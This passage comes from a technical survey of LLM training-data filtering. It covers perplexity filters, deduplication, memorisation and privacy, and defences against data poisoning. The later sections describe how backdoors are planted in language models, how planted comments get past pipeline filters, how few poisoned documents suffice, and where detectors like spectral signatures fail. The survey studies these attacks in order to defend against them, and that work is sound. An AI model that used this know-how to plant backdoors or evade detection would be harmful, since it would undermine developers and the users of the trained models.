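A high score can come from corrupted text, but also from legitimate writing that was rare in the reference model's training data. Whether specialist writing scores high therefore depends heavily on the reference model. Jargon-filled forums landed in CCNet's tail because their vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's. Ankner and colleagues instead trained their reference model on text from the Pile itself. When they kept the high-perplexity half of the Pile, the shares of biomedical papers, physics and mathematics papers, and computer code all fell by at least a factor of three, so much of that technical text must have had low perplexity. The three-billion-parameter model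 trained on the filtered Pile scored 2.91 on arithmetic, logic and algorithms, compared with 4.88 without filtering. The loss of technical text is a plausible cause, though Ankner and colleagues left that question to future work.

Part of the trouble with small languages is that the reference model has less text to train on. Wenzek and colleagues had about 45 times as much Wikipedia text in English as in Gujarati. They found that the distribution of perplexity varied widely between languages, and suspected that this reflected the size of each Wikipedia more than the quality of the web pages. A single cut-off would have removed very different shares of each language, so they set separate thresholds that divided each language's text into equal thirds.

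Simpler filters have the same problem. The rule requiring two common English words, which removed about half of the sample in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, would reject nearly every page in Gujarati. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project that adapts one set of filters to many languages, uses a separate list of common words for each. It also compared several ways of adapting other thresholds, and ruled out settings that would have removed over 75% of the text in at least one language, or removed nothing. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) drops the requirement that lines end with punctuation for Arabic, because informal Arabic web text often lacks it.

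Setting a separate threshold for each language does not protect dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans use. They found it in 0.18% of documents in a lightly filtered corpus and 0.0009% in one filtered strictly for educational value. Most of the 16 filters they ran on sample texts were more likely to keep the English associated with White Americans, which is also the variety often found on Wikipedia.

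Counts for a corpus called C4 show the effect of one filter, a list of banned words. Without the list, C4 has 395 million documents, and a classifier labels 447,032 of them as African American Language. With the list, it has 365 million, of which 280,604 have that label. The list therefore removed about 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language, compared with about 8% of all documents. The labelled documents make up only about a thousandth of the corpus, so a developer who checked only the overall removal rate would not see this difference. The figures show how uneven a filter's effects can be, though they don't measure perplexity filtering.

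One remedy would be to give each dialect its own threshold, as CCNet does for languages, but this requires a reliable way to identify dialects. Native speakers who checked a sample of the C4 documents found features of African American Language in only 45% of those the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in only 23% of those it gave a probability above 0.9. Many of the documents were lists of search terms and the names of musicians, so the 37% removal rate partly reflects the removal of such pages.

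### Fluent text that does harm

The opposite error is to keep harmful text because it is well written. A scam letter or a false medical article in ordinary prose has low perplexity, so a filter that removes only improbable documents will keep it. Averaging over a whole document makes this error more likely. Suppose a 500-word article on medicines has a perplexity of 20, and somebody replaces one correct dose with a dangerous one, so that the probability of that word falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The article's perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/500), to about 20.2, which is too small a change for any practical cut-off to separate the two versions.

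Scoring short spans can help, because in a window of four words the same change multiplies perplexity by 100^(1/4), or about 3.2. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) uses such windows to find passwords and other private details in code. It also reports how well surprise separates unwanted from ordinary content in eleven settings, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. Surprise separated private details in code fairly well (0.88), but it was weak at separating insecure from secure code (0.66) and no better than chance at separating fabricated citations from real ones (0.50). Scores were higher for risky medical advice (0.89) and risky financial advice (1.00). However, a model wrote the safer financial answers used for comparison, so differences in length or style may explain some of the perfect score.

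Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large model can tolerate a great deal of scrambled or irrelevant text, but that enough copies of a fluent falsehood, such as "The capital of France is Copenhagen", would teach it the wrong answer. In a brief check on four exam subjects, they found that web documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. Fluent falsehoods may therefore make up a small share of the corpus even though their wording is not improbable. Someone who plants harmful examples can also use ordinary wording.

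### Why a model may need rare examples

Deleting rare text can also remove things that a model has no other way to learn. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, made this argument for classification, in which a model learns to assign labels to examples. By his definition, a model memorises an example's label if it predicts the label after training on that example but probably would not have otherwise. Feldman argues that memorisation is necessary when the data has a long tail, even though a model that memorises will also memorise mistakes.

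Suppose a set of 100,000 labelled photographs contains 20,000 kinds of object that appear only once each. If each kind also makes up about 1 in 100,000 of the photographs the model is given in use, together they make up about 20% of them. A model that treats every one-off example as noise could get most of that 20% wrong. But each example affects only 0.001% of future cases, so a test that removed one example at a time would make them all look useless.

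In Feldman's analysis, the error that a model adds by failing to fit such examples is at least about

τ₁ × (number of examples seen once that the model fails to fit)

where τ₁ is the average share of future cases that belong to a kind seen exactly once in training. In our example, τ₁ is 1 in 100,000. The argument depends on τ₁ being about that large. If most one-off examples were flukes that would never recur, τ₁ would be close to zero and a model would gain little by memorising them.

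Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated how much each training example affects a model's accuracy on that example and on each test example. Retraining once for each omitted example would have taken far too much computing, so they trained models on random subsets of the data and compared those trained with an example to those trained without it. If 90% of the models trained with a photograph label it correctly, compared with 20% of those trained without it, its memorisation value is 0.7. A developer can then delete the examples with the highest values, retrain, and check whether accuracy falls further than it does after deleting the same number at random.

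The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes Feldman and Zhang's results as confirming the theory for images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model deal with new combinations of features. The survey notes that memorising may lower accuracy if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. Applying the theory to pretraining is further complicated by the lack of labels, though a fact that appears on only one web page is much like a one-off photograph.

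### Telling rare examples from mistakes

A filter would do less damage if it could separate useful rare examples from mislabelled ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, reports that the two are statistically indistinguishable at training time. One way to look for a difference is to track each example's loss, the error that training reduces, over time instead of measuring it once. For text, the loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

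A correctly labelled photograph of a rare dog breed and a mislabelled photograph of a common breed both have a high loss early in training. As the model learns about dogs in general, its loss on the rare breed should fall, because the breed shares features with others. Its loss on the mislabelled photograph should stay high unless the model memorises the mistake, because everything else it learns supports a different label. For text, a developer could save copies of a model during training and score each doubtful document with every copy, without ever training on the document. However, this can only identify rare examples that resemble others in the data, because the loss on a valid document unlike any other would also stay high.

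Marion and colleagues tested EL2N, a score that measures how far a model's predictions are from the right answer early in training. Scores taken after 14% of the training steps were of little use for choosing text. Scores taken after 55% were more informative, but even the best selection did not beat training on everything, and the method did about as well as random deletion. The experiment tested whether EL2N can be used to find useful text, so it is only indirect evidence about whether EL2N can be used to distinguish mistakes from text that is merely rare.

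Another approach compares two models' losses on the same text. Tyagi and colleagues describe Rho-1, which selects tokens whose loss is much higher for the model in training than for a reference model trained on curated data. Gibberish has a high loss under both models, so the difference is small and the method skips it. The difference is large for a rare but valid term if the curated data covered it, so the method selects that term. If the curated data didn't cover the term, the method skips it along with the gibberish.

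### Deleting, down-weighting or reviewing

Deletion makes most sense when the text is plainly broken, or when computing power is limited and the developer has already compared the bands on their own data. It is also the only one of the three options that keeps private details out of a dataset the developer intends to publish. Its main disadvantage is that later users cannot recover the text, even if they have a different purpose or reference model. Wenzek and colleagues avoided this by publishing a tool that lets others rebuild the corpus with its perplexity bands marked.

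Down-weighting keeps rare text but trains on it less. If a developer samples the rarest third of the corpus at a quarter of the rate of the rest, its share of the training text falls from 33% to 11%. Mistakes in the filter then do less damage, but harmful text also stays in the corpus. Down-weighting is suitable when the rare text is an unknown mix of valuable text and rubbish.

Tyagi and colleagues apply the idea to short spans. They mask each surprising span, which means the model still sees it as context but is not trained to predict it. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on code containing invented private details, then gave it roughly the first three-quarters of each detail and sampled the rest 128 times. Without masking, at least one sample came close to the hidden part for 66% of the details. With the strictest masking, this fell to 2%, and performance on the coding tasks did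 not drop much. When they masked the same amount of text at random, the figure was still 66% or higher.

The same scores worked less well for deletion than for masking. On a test of finding passwords and keys in code, the AUROC was 0.90, but every threshold that caught enough of them also removed too much ordinary code. Such errors can matter less in masking because the model often loses little by not learning to predict a harmless span. The masking experiments measured usefulness with only one coding library, so the evidence is narrow.

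Review is best for text that is too valuable to delete without reading. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) automates part of this review by giving high-perplexity examples a second quality check before selecting any of them for labelling. People cannot read the whole tail of a web crawl, since almost everything a filter flags will be harmless, but they can read a sample from each group of texts, divided by language, dialect and type of source. At one document a minute, a sample of 200 takes less than four hours. If 60 of the 200 are good, then roughly 24% to 36% of what the filter removes from that group is good text. The developer can use this estimate to set the group's threshold.

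## Removing repeated text from a training corpus

A perplexity filter rarely removes text that occurs too often, because a model predicts text better after training on copies of it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) report in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that a model trained on sentences of news commentary had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with a near-copy in the training data and 23.6 on those without one. They also found a garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decorations that occurred 61,036 times in C4. Developers remove such text by deduplication, which means searching for copies and usually keeping one.

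Repetition can be a warning sign for several reasons. A model may memorise repeated text and recite it, which matters most if the text is private. Copies also take up training time, and they inflate test scores if the same text is in both the training data and the test. About 4.6% of the C4 documents set aside for testing had a near-copy in the training set. Much of the near-duplicate text in C4 appears to come from programs that fill in a template, since the pages differ only in names, places and dates. Memorisation is the most direct harm, while the other problems mainly make a model worse or harder to evaluate.

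### Ways to find copies

The simplest method computes a short code, called a hash, from all the characters in each document. Identical documents have identical hashes, so a program can find them without comparing every pair. *Olmo 3* removes identical pages within each of 104 web crawls and then across all of them, and the second pass removes 43% of the pages left by the first. But adding a single comma changes the hash, so this method misses almost all edited copies.

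A suffix array finds passages that occur in several otherwise different documents. A suffix is the part of a text from some point to the end. To build the array, a program joins the whole corpus into one long string and sorts all its suffixes alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. The letters "ana" occur twice, and the two suffixes that begin with them are next to each other. The program can therefore find every repeated passage by comparing neighbours. Lee and colleagues look for shared runs of at least 50 tokens and remove each from one of the documents. Such runs contained 7.18% of the tokens in C4 and 19.4% of those in a corpus of news articles. The method misses templated pages if a changed name interrupts the text every few words, and it cannot match documents shorter than 50 tokens.

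MinHash finds whole documents that are nearly the same. It treats each document as a set of short word sequences and estimates the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B:

Jaccard(A, B) = (number of sequences in both A and B) / (number of sequences in A or B)

The instructions "Turn off the water at the main before you start" and "Turn off the gas at the main before you start" each contain eight three-word sequences. Five of these appear in both sentences and there are 11 different ones in total, so the similarity is 5/11, or 0.45. With five-word sequences, each sentence has six, two of which appear in both, and the similarity falls to 2/10, or 0.2.

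Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so MinHash uses a hash function to give each sequence an effectively random number and records only the smallest number in each document. In the three-word example, the smallest number across both sentences is equally likely to belong to any of the 11 sequences, and the recorded numbers match only if it belongs to one of the five sequences the sentences share. The probability of a match is therefore 5/11, which is the Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with many hash functions gives a good estimate of that similarity.

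Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, use 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight to find duplicates in FineWeb, a public corpus of English web text. They treat two documents as duplicates if all eight hash values agree in at least one group. Two documents with similarity s meet this condition with probability 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. Lee and colleagues use 450 groups of 20, which gives 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

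| Jaccard similarity | Probability of a match, FineWeb | Probability of a match, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Both have an effective cut-off near 0.75, but the second uses many more hash functions, so it separates pairs above the cut-off from pairs below it more sharply. Lee and colleagues then check each candidate pair directly by counting how many tokens must change to turn one document into the other.

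Lowering the cut-off catches more heavily edited copies but also treats documents that differ in substance as duplicates. At a cut-off of 0.8, two documents of the same length must share about 89% of their sequences. At 0.6 they need only share 75%, so a filter could delete a page even though a quarter of its text was original. Clustering makes such mistakes more common, because FineWeb puts two documents in the same cluster if both match a third, even if they don't match each other.

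Cut-offs are also hard to compare between corpora, because similarity depends on the length of the sequences being compared. Suppose two 500-word adverts come from the same template and differ in ten well-separated words. Their similarity is 0.82 with five-word sequences but 0.58 with thirteen-word ones. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), which describes another deduplicated corpus, uses a cut-off of 0.8 with sequences of 13 units, so it may well be stricter about what counts as a copy than a corpus that uses the same cut-off with shorter sequences.

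The last section described an article on medicines and an altered version with one dose changed. With 500 words and one difference, their similarity is 0.98, which is too high for any practical cut-off to separate them. FineWeb's method would keep one of them at random. With 99 unaltered copies and one altered copy, it would keep the altered one 1% of the time.

### How copies affect memorisation

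The main experiments on repetition date from 2021 and 2022. Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents and one on C4 without repeated passages. They generated 100,000 samples from each model without a prompt and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.926% for the original corpus, 0.189% without near-duplicates and 0.138% without repeated passages. Deduplication did not worsen perplexity on other text, and sometimes improved it by up to 10%.

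*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) reports that, on average, models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. The ratio would be ten if models generated sequences in proportion to how often they appear in the data. A model trained on ordinary data generated 1,427,212 sequences from its training set, while one trained on deduplicated data generated 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

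In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training passage and checked whether they reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A random sample of the Pile would have contained too few passages with hundreds of copies, so the researchers sampled passages at every level of repetition up to about 900. Each tenfold increase in copies added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of passages that models completed. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points.

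Models can complete some passages without memorising them, such as a list of consecutive numbers. To account for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same test to GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on different data. It completed about 6% of the passages, while a model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. The number of copies predicted memorisation less reliably in a family of models trained to fill in missing words. These models were more likely to memorise passages with 138 to 158 copies than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because many of the less repeated passages were mostly blank space.

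Carlini and colleagues also tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing repeated passages lowered the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies. Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication missed some versions of the most common passages, which is plausible because the copies it finds depend heavily on how a copy is defined.

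### What later studies change

*FictionalQA* (2025), which introduces a dataset for studying how models acquire facts, calls the link between repetition and memorisation the most widely corroborated result in the field. It adds that larger models can memorise text after fewer repetitions. A number of copies that was safe for the models of 2022 may therefore be unsafe for a larger one. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, lists as open questions whether repetition has the same effect on code as on prose and whether it matters when in training the copies occur.

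Newer work has also widened the definition of a copy. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on deduplicating the text that people give to models, reports that Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in 2024 that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact one. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) argues that whether two texts count as duplicates depends on the model. As models become more capable, two texts that have the same meaning but different wording increasingly cause the same adjustments during training. MinHash would miss most such pairs because they share few word sequences.

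Pythia is a family of models released in two versions, one trained on the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the deduplicated models memorised only slightly less, but deduplication may reduce memorisation more than this result suggests. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that both versions trained on about 300 billion tokens, while the deduplicated Pile has only about 207 billion. The deduplicated models therefore went through their data about 1.45 times, which put back some of the repetition. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) instead attributes the small difference to deduplication that was too coarse. Both explanations could be right, and we can't separate them using the Pythia models.

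Developers should multiply the number of copies of a text by the number of training passes, because repeated passes can also increase memorisation. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, a second pass through C4 with near-duplicates removed raised the share of memorised output from 0.189% to 0.264%.

### When a memorised string is private

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, measure how private a string is by the number of training documents that contain it, since the number of copies does not reveal this. They call a string k-eidetic memorised if somebody can extract it from the model and it occurs in at most k training documents. They consider memorisation more worrying when k is smaller. Reciting a phone number found on one page may violate somebody's privacy, while reciting a software licence found on thousands of websites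 reveals nothing private.

This definition does not account for how often a string occurs within each document. The paper lists nine random-looking strings that GPT-2 had memorised from a single document each, so k was 1, but they occurred between 10 and 311 times in those documents. Another document contained a list of web addresses, some of them repeated many times. Of the addresses that Carlini and colleagues tested, the largest GPT-2 model produced all those that occurred 33 or more times and none that occurred 17 or fewer times. A smaller version produced half of the frequent ones, and the smallest produced none. GPT-2 had made about 12 passes through its data, so it was trained nearly 400 times on an address that occurred 33 times. A model that made only one pass might need far more than 33 occurrences to memorise an address.

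A model is more likely to memorise a string that occurs more often in its training data, and a memorised string can be more private if it occurs in fewer documents. A developer who wants to find private strings at risk should record both counts and look for strings with many occurrences in few documents. Deduplicating whole documents, as OpenAI did for GPT-2, doesn't remove repeats within a page. Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting how much any one source contributes to the training data.

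The number of documents that contain a string is only a rough guide to whether the string is private. A random tracking code may appear on one page and not be sensitive, while the name of an unreleased product may be secret even though it appears in hundreds of a company's internal documents. A low count also doesn't make a secret safe to include. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to remove bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in the training data.

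### Harmless text with many copies

Most of the text that deduplication flags is harmless, such as licences, famous quotations, standard code and news agency reports that many sites reprint. These false positives matter less than those of a perplexity filter, because deduplication usually leaves one copy. But deduplication can do damage when it removes passages instead of whole documents. Text that credits an author often occurs in many places, and Lee and colleagues note that removing it could cause a model to learn the content without the attribution. Models can lose attributions even without such a filter. In the 2020 experiments, 31 of the samples that GPT-2 generated contained memorised code, almost always without the original authorship notice.

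A model may also need several copies to learn something useful. *FictionalQA* cites evidence that models do better on knowledge tests when the people and things they are asked about occur more often in the training data. One copy of a well-known speech may not be enough for a model to quote it correctly.

Penedo and colleagues found that removing too many copies can lower the quality of a whole corpus. They took 96 crawls from Common Crawl, which contained about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering, and deduplicated them together. Starting with the newest crawl, they removed from each older one any page that matched a newer page. This left 4 trillion tokens and removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on samples of 350 billion tokens. Models trained on the deduplicated data scored little better than models trained on the data before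 deduplication, and far below models trained on the corpus described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023).

To find out why, they looked at one crawl from 2013. Global deduplication had kept 31 billion tokens of it and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on this and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages, probably because good pages stay online for years and turn up in many crawls, so old pages with no later copy are more often low quality.

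Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and matched RefinedWeb's scores. Penedo and colleagues also tried lighter ways of removing copies across crawls, such as keeping one page per web address, but all made the results worse. They suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing copies from clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that doing the same to clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

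These results don't show that a hundred copies are safe, because the tests measured general ability and did not look for memorised text. The samples also contained under 2% of the 20 trillion tokens, so a page with one copy in each of the 96 crawls would appear in a sample fewer than twice on average. A developer who trained on the full corpus would include all 96 copies, far more than the ten that had a large effect in the experiments by Kandpal and colleagues. The best setting for general ability may therefore be a poor one for privacy.

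*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese that keeps one document from each cluster of repeated documents, but stores a weight that rises with the size of the cluster so that a developer can still train more on widely copied text. The weight is capped for very large clusters, which are usually spam or boilerplate. A developer worried about memorisation would want a low cap or no extra repetition.

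### Text injected across many pages

Deduplication might also help defend against someone who spreads the same message across many websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text added through public comment sections would reach a training corpus. They simulated the comments in archived pages instead of posting on real websites, then ran the pages through filters from one public pipeline, Dolma 3, which supplies the data for Olmo 3.

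About 3.4% of sampled pages had comments. For those pages, the results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the rates in the paper:

| Step | Share that survived the step | Comments left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the text from the page | 71.9% | 719 |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 207 |
| English only | 40.4% | 84 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 39 |

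The filters let through about 5.5% of the pages whose comments had survived extraction. Multiplying this by the earlier rates gives 0.13% of all pages, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 0.15%. The rules caused most of the losses, but they apply to whole pages and were not designed to detect planted text. Pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

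Graf and colleagues also included document-level deduplication, but they report only that it "did not affect survival" and give no separate rate. Two 500-word pages that share only a 37-word comment have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.03, which may explain the result. A suffix array might find the comment if it were long enough and identical on both pages, but they don't report testing this. Olmo 3's own pipeline has a suffix-array stage after MinHash to remove repeated boilerplate, so it might remove more identical comments than the simulation did.

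An inclusion rate of 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. It also amounts to far more than the few hundred documents that can be enough to plant a backdoor. The comparison with Wikipedia assumes that an attacker reaches every page with comments, but in another count by Graf and colleagues, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. Using only those pages would lower the rate to about 0.03%, and protections that the archived pages don't show could lower it further. Other developers' pipelines may give different results.

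The planted text could still affect a model. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.01% of the tokens came from text favouring one company or product over a rival. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured name in 71.2% of tests, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean data. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, these rates fell to 54.6% and 51.3%. The experiment used simple preferences and small models, so it provides little evidence about more harmful behaviour in large ones.

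Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages before training, which might remove planted text that the filters miss. In a test, 1.2% of passages of random characters survived rewriting, compared with 65.3% of ordinary-sounding claims. Rewriting could even make repeated claims harder to find, because each copy may be worded differently.

Graf and colleagues recommend separating comments from the main text when extracting pages, and applying different filters to each. A developer could then deduplicate the comments alone, so that the surrounding articles no longer hide the copies. This would catch identical and lightly edited messages. To find the same claim in entirely different words, the developer would have to compare meanings, and would then need to distinguish a coordinated campaign from many people who happen to agree.

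## Searching a training set for planted examples

Someone who plants examples in a training set can evade a filter for improbable or repeated text by wording each example naturally and differently. However, the examples must still teach the model something, and what it learns from them may distinguish them from the rest of the data. In 2018, two groups of researchers published defences for classifiers based on this idea and tested them on attacks that mislabel examples. For instance, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model would then mistake any stop sign with that sticker for a speed limit sign.

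### Activation clustering

A model that has learned this backdoor has two different reasons for calling something a speed limit. A genuine sign has the features that the model associates with speed limits, while a poisoned picture has the features of a stop sign plus a sticker. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should show up in the model's activations, which are the numbers its units produce in response to an input. Their method has five steps:

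1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group these records by label and compress each one to about ten numbers.
4. Divide each group into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the examples are as close as possible to the nearer one.
5. Decide which of the clusters, if any, is poisoned.

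The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. The simplest rule is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. A developer who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most 20% of a class would therefore suspect any cluster smaller than that. The rule is less useful when there is more poison, since one class with 30% poison split 71 to 29, much like the most uneven clean class.

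A more reliable check is to leave out the suspect cluster, train a new model on everything else and see how it labels the excluded examples. It should recognise genuine speed limits, but it should label the poisoned pictures as stop signs because it has never learned the backdoor. Chen and colleagues divide the number of examples the new model gives their original label by the number it gives the most common other label, and suspect the cluster if the result is below 1. Across ten classes, the poisoned clusters scored at most 0.13 and the clean ones at least 3.5. The disadvantage is having to train another model.

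When 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of the examples in the correct cluster. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation came from what the model had learned. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. In the reviews, the class labelled "negative" split into clusters of 4,798 and 479, and the characteristic words of the smaller cluster included "good", "fun" and the trigger.

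Poison made up between 10% and 33% of a class in these experiments. K-means is much less likely to isolate a tiny group, because it splits the data in the way that accounts for the most variation. If a share p of a class lies at a distance d from the rest, separating it accounts for p(1 − p)d² of the variation per example. Suppose the clean examples also form two equal halves, such as day and night photographs, whose centres are a distance g apart. Separating the halves accounts for g²/4. With 10% poison, k-means isolates the poison if d is more than about 1.7 times g. With 0.1% poison, d must be more than about 16 times g. Otherwise k-means separates day from night and leaves the poison inside one of the halves.

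### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of dividing the class in two. They also start by training a model on the suspect data. For each label, they take the model's representation R(xᵢ) of each example xᵢ, which is the list of activations from a late layer. They calculate the class average, R̄, and subtract it from every representation. They then put the results in a matrix with one row per example and find its top right singular vector, v, which is the direction in which the class varies most. The score is

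τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

This score is the squared distance of the example from the class average, measured along v. They remove the examples with the highest scores and train a model from scratch on the rest.

To see why this might work, suppose 10% of a class is poisoned and the average poisoned example lies 10 units from the average clean one. Clean examples are nine times as numerous, so the class average is 1 unit from the clean average and 9 units from the poisoned one. If the gap between the clean and poisoned averages is large enough to dominate the variation in the class, v points along it, and a typical clean example scores about 1 while a typical poisoned example scores about 81.

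The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each class. Suppose a class has 5,000 items, 500 of them poisoned, and the developer sets the limit at 500. The method removes 750 items, so it discards 250 clean ones even if it ranks every poisoned item above every clean one. If only 400 of the poisoned items score in the top 750, it discards 350 clean items and leaves 100 poisoned ones.

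The method removes more clean data if the developer doesn't know which class is poisoned, because it then has to process all of them. With ten classes of 5,000, it removes 7,500 of the 50,000 items, or 15% of the data. At least 7,000 of these are clean, so the precision is at most 6.7%. The method can also miss poisoned items if the developer underestimates how many there are. A developer who assumed 250 poisoned items in the first class would remove 375 items and leave at least 125 poisoned ones behind.

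Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In the eight attacks they highlight, at most 7 of the 500 remained after the removal step. When they added 250, as many as 57 remained. Even in that case, the retrained model gave the attacker's chosen label to only 2.0% of test images containing the trigger, compared with 74.2% before the removal and 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 92% to 93%. The defence worked without finding every poisoned image, because too few remained to teach the model the backdoor.

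They also prove a condition under which the method separates nearly all the poisoned examples from nearly all the clean ones. Let s be the poisoned share of the class, let Δ be the distance between the averages of the two groups, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/s

The condition requires the averages to be about 7.7σ apart when the poisoned share is 10%, 24σ apart at 1%, and 490σ apart for 250 examples in 10 million. The method may succeed with smaller gaps, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary and Tran and colleagues did not try to make it as tight as possible. But it is a reason to expect the method to work poorly when the poison is a tiny share of the data.

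Both methods can also miss poisoned examples that resemble clean data inside the model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with no visible trigger. The method selected about 135 images from a class containing 100 poisoned ones, and in most of the tests it found none of them, even though it was told which class to examine. A random selection of that size would have contained about 15 poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that activation clustering separates poisoned from clean examples poorly when the trigger is a single pixel.

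### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers often describe an attack by the share of the data it poisons. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, reports attacks on code models that succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned. The largest experiments on language models suggest the share is the wrong quantity to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. They varied model size, the amount of clean text and the number of planted documents (100, 250 or 500), and repeated each combination three times.

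The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 planted documents, but they saw no successful attack with 100. The table shows what share of the training text the 250 documents made up when each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The middle two shares are calculated from the planted documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

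| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A percentage cut-off becomes less suitable as the corpus grows. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. In the largest corpus here, that would be about 155,000 documents of average length, so a developer who searched only for groups of that size would miss a group of 250. A filter that removes the most suspicious 1% of a corpus would also discard 20 times as many clean documents to catch the same 250 planted ones if the corpus were 20 times larger.

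A filter is better judged by how many planted documents it leaves behind. If 100 is too few for an attack to work, a filter needs to catch 60% of 250 planted documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. But 100 is not a safe limit in general, because an attack with that many documents failed for one behaviour in models of certain sizes, and other attacks may need fewer.

Souly and colleagues found similar results for fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service.

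The experiments tested only simple behaviours, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The largest model was probably far smaller than today's leading models. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and drew no general conclusion about what makes a backdoor last. The poisoned documents in the main experiment contained long stretches of random text, which a perplexity filter would probably remove, but fluent poison would be harder to find.

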